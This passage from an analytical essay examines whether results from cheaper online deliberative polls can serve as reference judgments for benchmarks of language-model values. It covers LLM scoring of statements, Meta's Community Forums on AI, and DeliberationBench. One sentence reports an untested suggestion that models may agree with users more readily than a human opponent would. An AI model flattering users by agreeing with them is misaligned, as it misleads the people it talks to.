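In the larger of their two polls, the median τ was 0.248 among people who deliberated and 0.296 among people who only answered the surveys. This means that 37.6 per cent of pairs swapped order in the deliberating group, compared with 35.2 per cent in the survey-only group. Most of this swapping would therefore have happened without deliberation, which added a little over two percentage points in this poll and nearly three in the other. These effects are consistent across questions but small.

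They are also weaker evidence against conformity than Goyal and colleagues suggest. Nobody would change places if everyone moved part of the way towards the same average, but participants talk in separate groups, each with its own average. Suppose one person starts at 6 in a group that averages 2, and another starts at 5 in a group that averages 9. If both move halfway towards their group's average, the first ends at 4 and the second at 7, so conformity alone has made them swap places.

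The survey-only group didn't get the briefing material either, so some of the extra mixing may come from reading it. The measure can't separate any of the three causes from the others.

### Justification and novelty

Goyal and colleagues used a language model to score 6,232 statements from a third event on the Stanford platform, Shaping Our Future, held with 38 American colleges and universities in 2021. The 617 participants discussed electoral reform, climate policy and economic policy in 116 groups. The model scored whether each statement opposed the proposal (0), was neutral (1) or supported it (2), and also scored its justification and novelty from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the scores for each group and proposal and compared the averages with the change in the group's average opinion on a scale from 0 to 10.

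Groups whose statements were half a point more supportive moved 0.8 points further towards the proposal. When justification was one point above average, the same half-point difference was associated with a shift of about 1.0 points. Novelty did not significantly change the relationship. On a typical proposal, 28 per cent of the group said nothing. These people also moved towards the views they heard, by about 0.6 points for each half-point of support.

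When a group makes many supportive statements, its members hear more arguments in favour, but they also learn that most speakers are in favour. The link between statements and shifts therefore fits persuasion and conformity equally well. The result for justification is more informative, because people who simply follow the majority shouldn't care how well it argues. However, examples and anecdotes counted as justification, so the result may reflect stories more than reasons. Groups that were already warming to a proposal may also have offered more examples in its favour. Goyal and colleagues accept that their data don't establish cause and effect.

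The result for justification is also statistically fragile. The analysis has 460 observations from 116 groups, about four per group, but its standard errors are calculated as if the observations were independent. The estimate is 2.3 standard errors from zero, so a within-group correlation of about 0.13, which gives a design effect of 1.4, would be enough to make it non-significant.

The data also don't show that justification matters more than novelty. The estimated effects on the link between support and opinion change are 0.47 for justification and −0.12 for novelty. If the two estimates are uncorrelated, the difference of 0.59 has a standard error of about 0.36, so it is not significant. The study's failure to find an effect of novelty is a weak reason for moderators to stop encouraging new arguments.

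### How well a language model scores statements

The scoring method comes from Gelauff, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*. GPT-4 received the proposal, everything participants had said about it so far and the statement to be scored. It then rated from 1 to 5 how far it agreed with a description of the statement, and added a one-sentence explanation. Eight research assistants scored the same 30 statements, with these average results:

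| Description of the statement | Assistants | Model | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes examples or anecdotes to support its point | 3.14 | 2.50 | −0.64 (−0.98 to −0.34) |
| Introduces new ideas, perspectives or solutions | 3.35 | 2.93 | −0.42 (−0.67 to −0.15) |
| Builds on earlier statements and the proposal | 3.79 | 4.03 | +0.24 (0.05 to 0.42) |
| Raises points likely to improve the discussion | 3.79 | 4.10 | +0.31 (0.04 to 0.54) |

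The model gave lower ratings than the assistants on justification and novelty and higher ratings on the other two criteria. Its ratings were still usually closer to the average of the other assistants than a single assistant's were. Pairs of assistants did better than the model on justification, and groups of three did better on all four criteria.

People disagree about these scores too, which is part of the problem. The assistants' agreement ranged from 0.45 to 0.61 on an index where 0 is what random answers would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Even deciding whether a statement supports a proposal is difficult, and when Goyal and colleagues asked four graduate students to do so for 40 statements, all four agreed on only 15.

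If the model scores every group 0.64 points too low, the ranking of groups within one format stays the same. Comparisons between formats are less reliable because the error may differ between them. Speech recognition garbles some words in spoken statements before the model scores them, while typed statements arrive intact. If the model scored spoken justification 0.64 points too low and typed justification correctly, text would appear 0.64 points better even if people argued equally well in both formats.

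Gelauff and colleagues also drop statements of fewer than 100 characters. On video this mostly removes brief remarks and technical queries, but in a text chat it could remove much of the discussion. The cutoff would exclude "How would you pay for that?", though a short question like this may be the most useful contribution anyone makes.

The method is more reliable for comparing versions of the same platform. Gelauff and colleagues used it to study the platform's private prompts to quiet participants. Participants asked to speak within 30 seconds in 10.4 per cent of cases when the prompt appeared, compared with 6.4 per cent when the software randomly withheld it. Their contributions scored about as well with or without the prompt. Prompting produced roughly one extra request to speak for every 25 prompts, so quiet participants probably spoke somewhat less during the later year when a fault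 hid the prompts.

### Do people become more open to the other side?

People may change their minds during a discussion without becoming more willing to seek out opposing information. Herne, Grönlund and Söderlund (2025), in *Can Organized Deliberation Reduce Confirmation Bias?*, tested this with 171 residents of Turku, Finland, who discussed the city's transport policy on Zoom for three hours in May 2020. Trained moderators led the small groups. Before and after the event, participants saw eight headlines about private cars, four favourable and four critical, and said which articles they were willing to read. Their bias score rose when they chose headlines that matched their own view and fell when they chose opposing ones.

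The average score was 1.01 before the discussion and 1.05 after it, on a scale from −8 to 8. The published test implies a standard error of about 0.22 for the change, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.5. Discussion almost certainly didn't eliminate the bias, but it could have reduced it by up to 40 per cent without the study detecting it. People with the most extreme opinions about cars were the most selective both times.

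Opinions still became more critical of cars during the event. If participants go back to reading mainly what they agree with, those who moved against their earlier views may not keep their new opinions for long. But the study measured only which articles people said they would read, immediately after the event, and it had no control group that did the task twice. Herne and colleagues suggest that a longer or in-person event might reduce the bias more, but they tested only one format.

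### What a comparison of two formats would need

None of these studies randomly assigned people to discuss the same issue in different formats. The Irish and German studies compare reading with a more active treatment, which took place in person in Ireland and in writing in Germany. The Geneva experiment compares procedures. Westwood, Goyal and colleagues, and Herne and colleagues each describe how people behaved in one kind of online discussion. Stromer-Galley and colleagues compared transcripts of text chat and in-person discussion, but they had only eight groups and studied disagreement rather than what changes opinions.

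In the Finnish trial of three formats, participants on the automated platform gave the lowest ratings for how well others justified their opinions, and changed their own views on fuel taxes the least. Poorer arguments could explain the smaller shift, but so could weaker pressure to agree. Recordings of all three formats, if they exist, would let researchers check whether people on the platform gave fewer reasons.

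A new trial could separate the causes better by surveying participants after they read the briefing and again after they talk. The change up to the first of these surveys would measure the effect of reading, and any effect of the format should appear only in the change between the two. The survey before the discussion might itself make people stick to their answers, as taking a position at the start seems to have done in Geneva, though a private answer is less binding than a public one. Giving that survey to only a random half of the participants would show whether this happens.

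Randomly assigning participants to groups within each format would help to measure the influence of other people, because the number of supporters of a proposal each participant met would then depend on chance. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, developed a statistical method for measuring persuasion within small groups separately from measurement error, and applied it to a large randomised deliberation.

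Coders would need to score the transcripts without knowing the format, as far as possible. They should also compare whole discussions rather than average scores per message, since one long post may contain as many reasons as a dozen spoken turns. If a language model did most of the scoring, people would have to check a sample from every format. In the test by Gelauff and colleagues, the gap between model and assistants on justification had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points from one statement to the next. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that the model's error differed by 0.2 points between two formats, researchers would need human scores for about

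2 × (2.8 × 0.9 / 0.2)² ≈ 320

statements in each format, or more if statements from the same discussion resemble each other.

Even a well-scored transcript can't show that better arguments caused a larger shift in opinion, because researchers don't randomly assign who hears them. The trial could test this by having moderators ask for reasons in a random half of the groups in each format. If opinions then moved further in those groups, and by a similar amount in person and online, better moderation might recover some of what online discussion loses.

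## Whether judgments from cheaper formats can serve as a reference for model values

Anyone who wants to check the values behind a language model's answers needs human judgments to compare them with. Ordinary surveys supply plenty, but when the subject is unfamiliar, people answer before they have thought about it. Some companies and researchers have started to use the opinions people hold after deliberating instead. Several of the largest deliberations on how AI should behave ran on Stanford's automated platform, which on average changed opinions less than the other two formats in the Finnish trial.

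### What a reference judgment needs

A reference judgment is the human judgment that a model's answer must match to score well. The people who give it should understand the question, but deliberation doesn't guarantee that they will. After their weekend of deliberation, participants in Finland still answered fewer than half of the questions about fuel taxes correctly, so their opinions on that subject are a doubtful reference in any format.

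If deliberation changes opinions, the change should come from reasons and not from a wish to fit in. None of the studies described so far establishes that it does, for any format. Well-justified statements go together with larger shifts in opinion, but nobody has shown that the justifications cause the shifts.

Participants' judgments should also last. If participants return to their old views within a year, a benchmark built on the new ones would measure models against opinions the participants no longer hold. Some changes of opinion are legitimate, though, because the facts have changed. Hewitt and colleagues left immigration out of DeliberationBench because the relevant information had changed since the last poll on it.

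Participants should resemble the population whose values the model is supposed to reflect, and someone has to decide which population that is.

Finally, a model shouldn't pass when the reference comes from one reasonable format and fail when it comes from another. The formats can produce different averages as long as the verdict on the model stays the same. Whether it does depends on what the benchmark takes from the poll.

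### Direction, level and spread

A benchmark can score a model on the direction in which deliberation moved opinion, the level of support afterwards, or the spread of views. The choice matters a great deal for the Finnish initiative to abolish the diesel vehicle tax. Jäske reported these averages on a scale from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree). Beside each is the label it would get if a benchmark split the scale at its midpoint.

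| Format | Before | After | Direction | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated platform | 6.2 | 5.5 | Down | Support |
| Zoom | 6.2 | 5.0 | Down | None |
| In person | 6.0 | 4.2 | Down | Oppose |

A benchmark that tested whether a model becomes less supportive after reading the arguments would give the same result whichever of the three formats was used as the reference. If the benchmark used the groups' judgments as labels instead, a model that favours abolition would be marked right with labels from the platform groups and wrong with labels from the hotel groups.

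This reversal is probably not just chance. If final opinions have a standard deviation of 3 points and the design effect is 1.45, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 5.0 to 6.0 for the platform and 3.7 to 4.7 for the hotel. The platform average is only just above the midpoint, so its label is uncertain, but the gap between the two formats is almost four standard errors.

A few flipped labels can change how models rank. If changing the format flips 10 labels out of 100, one model's lead over another can shift by up to 20 points, because each flip can make one model's right answer wrong and the other's wrong answer right.

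Labelling an average as for or against can also misidentify the majority, whatever the format. If six people answer 6 and four answer 1, the average is 4.0 even though six out of ten are in favour. Grönlund and colleagues took this risk when they inferred from a combined average of 4.9 that the diesel initiative had lost its majority. A benchmark should use the share of participants on each side.

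Comparing levels of support directly, without labels, doesn't solve the format problem. Across the four Finnish initiatives, the shifts in support on the platform and in the hotel correlate at 0.98, but the final averages correlate at only 0.21. The fuel-price initiative ended as the most popular of the four on the platform and the third most popular in the hotel. Four questions are far too few to estimate either correlation well, and the first is high mainly because support rose for both drug initiatives and fell for both fuel initiatives. Still, opinion can move in the same direction in two formats while the final ranking of the proposals differs.

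The spread of views matters because a model can match the average answer without representing anyone, as when half the public answers 0, the other half answers 10, and the model always answers 5. Benchmark designers also can't assume that deliberation narrows the spread. In Meta's forums of 2022 and 2023, Goyal and colleagues found that the spread widened on some questions and narrowed on others among people who deliberated. The published Finnish results don't give the spread for each format, so we can't tell from them whether it depends on the format.

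### Public forums on how AI should behave

Meta has run several deliberative polls, called Community Forums, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants in the 2023 forum discussed what principles should guide chatbots. In 2024, they discussed how AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, should personalise what they do and interact with users, according to the lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for an industry-wide forum on AI agents, which the lab describes in *People Shaping AI*.

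All three ran on the automated platform. The table uses the platform records that Gelauff and colleagues published, and the average time is calculated from the total hours people spent in their rooms.

| Forum | Countries | People given a room | Scheduled small-group time | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, October 2023 | 4 | 1,602 | 3.8 hours | 2.0 hours |
| AI agents, October 2024 | 5 | 911 | 3.0 hours | 2.0 hours |
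| AI agents (industry-wide), November 2025 | 2 | 535 | 2.5 hours | 1.7 hours |

By the same calculation, people in the Finnish trial's platform groups spent 3.5 hours in their rooms. The forums on AI therefore used the same format with less discussion time, and the 2025 forum also took place during the year when a fault hid the platform's speaking prompts.

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of one of these events. The polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,300 members of its opt-in panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About a third were interested in taking part, and the organisers invited 3,974 of them. Of those invited, 1,545 (39 per cent) deliberated. In the control group, 1,108 people (74 per cent of those assigned to it) completed both surveys.

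Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative and weight the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but weighting by these can't correct for an interest in AI or a willingness to spend a weekend discussing it. The difference in completion rates also weakens the comparison with the control group, because people could stay in that group without giving up any of their weekend.

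Among American participants, the share who thought AI has a positive impact rose from 49.8 per cent before the forum to 54.4 per cent after it, so the answer recorded in a benchmark of majority views would have changed. However, the new majority could be due to chance in who took part. With 393 American participants, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the second figure runs from about 49.5 to 59.3 per cent, even before allowing for weighting and discussion groups.

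On whether AI has a positive impact, the country a benchmark uses matters much more than whether people have deliberated. After the forum, 81.7 per cent of Brazilian participants thought the impact was positive, 27 points more than in the United States. The largest change during deliberation in any of the four countries was 8.8 points, in Spain.

Chang and colleagues also point out that unchanged opinions count as considered judgments, since participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. That is reasonable, but it makes the level of support the main result of a forum, and in Finland that level was what differed most between formats.

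The 2025 forum's final sample had 503 participants from India and the United States. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them for medical or financial ones, but they became more open to these uses if the agent had safeguards, such as asking for approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants in both countries preferred agents adapted to their culture, and wanted an agent to ask users about this instead of guessing from their location or language.

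Companies use such results when designing products. In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta says the forum helped shape some of the most basic design choices in its AI products. Changing the format would probably not affect an instruction for an AI model to ask before spending a user's money, but it might affect a decision that depends on whether 48 or 54 per cent of people support something.

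### Benchmarks built on deliberated opinion

DeliberationBench measures a model's influence on users, not the values in the model's own answers. Three of the four polls it uses ran on the Stanford platform. The fourth, the in-person America in One Room event of 2019, supplied only nine of the proposals.

Hewitt and colleagues found that models and polls correlate across proposals. This correlation would be just as strong if the platform had halved every shift, so a uniform loss of effect online wouldn't matter, but it would matter if the platform weakened the shifts on only some topics, as it seems to have done in Finland.

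The same models resembled the polls much less in their effect on the spread of views. On the 11-point scale, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose by about 0.1 in the conversations with models. That rise didn't differ significantly from the change among people who had chatted about travel (p = 0.07), so there is little evidence that the models drove people apart. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed in the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may agree with users more readily than a political opponent would, but they didn't test this.

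Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* proposes adding DeliberationBench to model cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. It notes that this would require a continual supply of new deliberative polls, and most would presumably have to be online to be affordable. Hewitt and colleagues don't want developers to train models to match the polls, partly because a model might sometimes inform people better than a poll did. Differences between formats are another reason for caution, since training a model on results from an online platform would also train it on any effect the platform itself has on opinion.

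A second benchmark tests whether models can imitate people who deliberate. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) gave models the characteristics of participants in the 2019 event, such as party, age and education. The models answered the survey questions, read balanced briefing material and answered again. On five questions about the opposing party, the human participants' hostility fell by 0.21 points on a 0–10 scale. Hostility rose by 0.50 among GPT-5.1's personas and hardly changed among DeepSeek V3's. It fell by 1.04 to 1.42 among the personas of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, which is five to seven times the human change. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these results are more informative about the method than about current AI.

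The human and model interventions differed, although Wali and Tayyab describe them as identical. The models only read, while the people also spent a long weekend talking and questioning experts. If meeting opponents is what reduced hostility, the personas that barely changed after reading may have been the most realistic, even though the benchmark counts them as failures.

The size of the failures is uncertain too. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 points among the personas of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. Subtracting this as a control leaves an effect of −1.36 − (−0.75) = −0.61 for Gemini, about three times the human change instead of six or seven. The human figure would need a similar adjustment. If the event had taken place online and produced half the shift, Gemini's ratio would double without any change in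 the model. The finding that GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the size of the human shift.

Other benchmarks have models deliberate with each other. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), models rate a list of considerations and rank policy options before and after a simulated discussion. The second questionnaire includes each model's earlier answers, which Wali and Tayyab avoided because the human participants didn't see theirs. *Can LLMs deliberate?* covers 1,980 simulated discussions on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies and finds their discourse quality statistically indistinguishable from that of human deliberation. As with comparisons between human formats, the lack of a detectable difference doesn't establish equivalence.

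None of these benchmarks compares a model's answers about what a chatbot should do with what the public concluded. The Community Forums would make that fairly easy. One question in 2023 was whether people should be able to use a chatbot to help them form relationships with others who don't know they are using one. A benchmark could include the same question, or test how a model responds when a user asks for such help.

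### Are direction and learning enough?

Opinions usually move the same way online as in person, and people learn about as much. This is a good argument for using cheaper formats in a benchmark that uses only the direction of change, as long as the benchmark leaves out questions on which opinion barely moved. For example, support for the Finnish fuel-price initiative fell on the platform by an amount that could be chance, so even the direction of that change is an unreliable reference.

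The argument fails for levels of support, because similar learning doesn't guarantee similar opinions. The Zoom groups in Finland learned at least as much as the hotel groups but changed their opinions less.

Cost is a better argument, because money saved on hotels can pay for more participants. Suppose a place in a hotel costs five times as much as one on the platform, so that the same budget covers either 200 people in person or 1,000 online. With the assumptions used for the diesel tax, the standard errors of the final averages are

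3 × √(1.45/200) = 0.255 in person and 3 × √(1.45/1,000) = 0.114 online

If the in-person result is the right one, the online poll's error also includes any difference caused by the format. The online poll is then more accurate only if that difference is smaller than

√(0.255² − 0.114²) = 0.23 points

The final averages on the platform and in the hotel differed by 0.2 points on cannabis, 0.5 on drug-use rooms, 1.3 on the diesel tax and 1.9 on fuel prices. Some of each difference is due to chance, but on the two fuel questions, adding more participants would not have removed the difference caused by the format.

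The money saved by polling online is more valuable if it pays for polls in more countries. For a model with users all over the world, an online poll in ten countries would probably be a better reference than an in-person poll in two countries, given how much Brazilians and Americans differed in 2023.

### In-person results as an anchor

The calculation above assumes that the in-person result is right. Much research on deliberation makes a similar assumption. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, on the 2021 climate poll, examines whether the automated platform can reproduce the known effects of in-person events.

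There are some reasons to prefer in-person results. Grönlund and colleagues report that participants in the hotel gained more understanding of other people's perspectives than those online. Perceived fairness also matters, because Hewitt and colleagues' case for using the polls as a standard depends on people accepting the process. Finnish participants rated the automated moderator as the least even-handed, which weakens that case for the platform, though not for video calls with a human moderator.

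The Finnish results suggest that an organiser who accepted in-person results as the standard couldn't use a single correction to adjust online results to match. On the two drug initiatives, the average shift was 1.0 point on the platform and 1.25 in the hotel, so a correction based on them would multiply platform shifts by 1.25. This would predict in-person falls of 0.5 points for fuel prices and 0.9 for the diesel tax, but the actual fall was 1.8 for both.

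An anchor therefore needs in-person data on the same questions, or at least very similar ones. A company could randomly assign some participants in its next forum to meet in person. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 2.5 points and the design effect were the same, it would need about 570 people in each format for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point difference between the formats in the average shift. The 2023 forum had enough participants for this in total, but not in any one country.

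### A larger shift isn't always a better one

The objection to using in-person deliberation as the reference is that people may change their minds more in person because they want to get on with each other. In the Geneva experiment, opinions changed most where the discussion was poorest, so a large shift in opinion doesn't guarantee good reasoning.

The Finnish results don't fit the simplest version of this objection. If people in the hotel had just followed the majority, average opinion should have moved further in the direction it already leaned. But on cannabis, fuel prices and the diesel tax, it moved away from its initial leaning, most of all in person. It moved further the way it leaned only on drug-use rooms.

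Subtler kinds of pressure could still explain the difference. Someone who wants cheap diesel may find it harder to say so at a table with people who worry about the climate, or may defer to the most confident speaker. People might also give answers they think the organisers would approve of, and feel more pressure to do so as guests in a hotel.

*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes the result of a deliberative poll as a picture of what the whole public would think under good conditions. If people reach different conclusions when they deliberate in a hotel and on a video platform, either both formats offer good conditions and the public has no single considered opinion, or at least one format falls short. Showing which format falls short would require evidence about the discussions themselves as well as about how far opinions moved.

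Among formats in which people read the material, hear both sides and get a chance to speak, current evidence gives no strong reason to treat one result as the truth and the others as errors. An organiser can still reject a format that doesn't meet these conditions, such as a message board that most people never read, without first deciding whether meeting in person is better than meeting on Zoom.

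### Disagreement between formats as uncertainty

If no format is clearly right, a benchmark can treat the differences between them as part of the uncertainty in its reference. For a single poll, the combined standard error is

√(sampling error² + format error²)

On the diesel tax, the three final averages have a standard deviation of 0.66. Sampling alone would produce about 0.24, which leaves √(0.66² − 0.24²), or about 0.61, for the format. Including this variation widens the 95 per cent interval around the platform's average of 5.5 from about 5.0–6.0 to about 4.2–6.8. On cannabis, where the formats agreed more closely, the margin grows only from 0.5 to 0.6 points on either side.

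Three formats are too few for a precise estimate, so these numbers are only illustrative. Given numbers like these, a benchmark could still use the cannabis result as an approximate level of support. On the diesel tax, it should penalise a model only for an extreme answer or for claiming that informed people clearly agree.

A simpler option is to publish a model's score against each format separately. If one model beats another with every format, their ranking doesn't depend on which format was used. If the order changes, the benchmark hasn't shown that either model is better.

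A weakness of both approaches is that the range depends on which formats the organiser includes. Adding a badly run text chat would make almost any question look uncertain. The organiser should set minimum standards for attendance, reading and balance before seeing the results. Formats can also produce the same judgment because they share a flaw. All the Finnish groups received the same booklet, so comparing them could not have shown whether it left out an important argument.

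There is almost no data for estimating format error on questions about AI. The three industry forums each used one format. The closest evidence is Nesta's trial on AI in public services, which found no difference in attitudes between online and in-person workshops but could easily have missed an effect that was a third smaller online. Until someone runs a forum on AI behaviour in two formats, researchers who base a benchmark on these forums can report its sampling error but will have to guess its format error.

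### From policy questions to moral dilemmas

Almost all the trials in this field concern public policy, whereas many tests of a model's values pose moral dilemmas, such as whether to report a friend who has committed a crime. Policy questions usually involve facts that participants can learn and a government that will act on the answer. Because a dilemma often states all its facts, the knowledge tests used in deliberative polls would have little to measure.

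That could make the format matter less. In Finland, results differed less between formats on drug policy, where people could draw on their values, than on the more technical fuel taxes. But without new facts, any change in opinion has to come from arguments and from other people, which are what a format is most likely to affect. The nearest precedent is the set of choice dilemmas that Kiesler and colleagues gave to students in the 1980s. Groups that discussed them by computer shifted more than groups that met in person, the opposite of the pattern in Finland, but they were making joint decisions, which are a poor guide to private moral judgments.

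The questions in the Community Forums lie somewhere in between, because they concern both product policy and values. Examples are whether a chatbot may give answers that some people find offensive, and whether it should draw on the views of national organisations regardless of their human rights records. A developer can use the public's answers directly, because the questions are about what a model should do. Using those answers to judge how a model handles a friend's crime would require evidence that people who agree on these questions also agree on how to handle such a case, and that the format affects both kinds of judgment in the same way.
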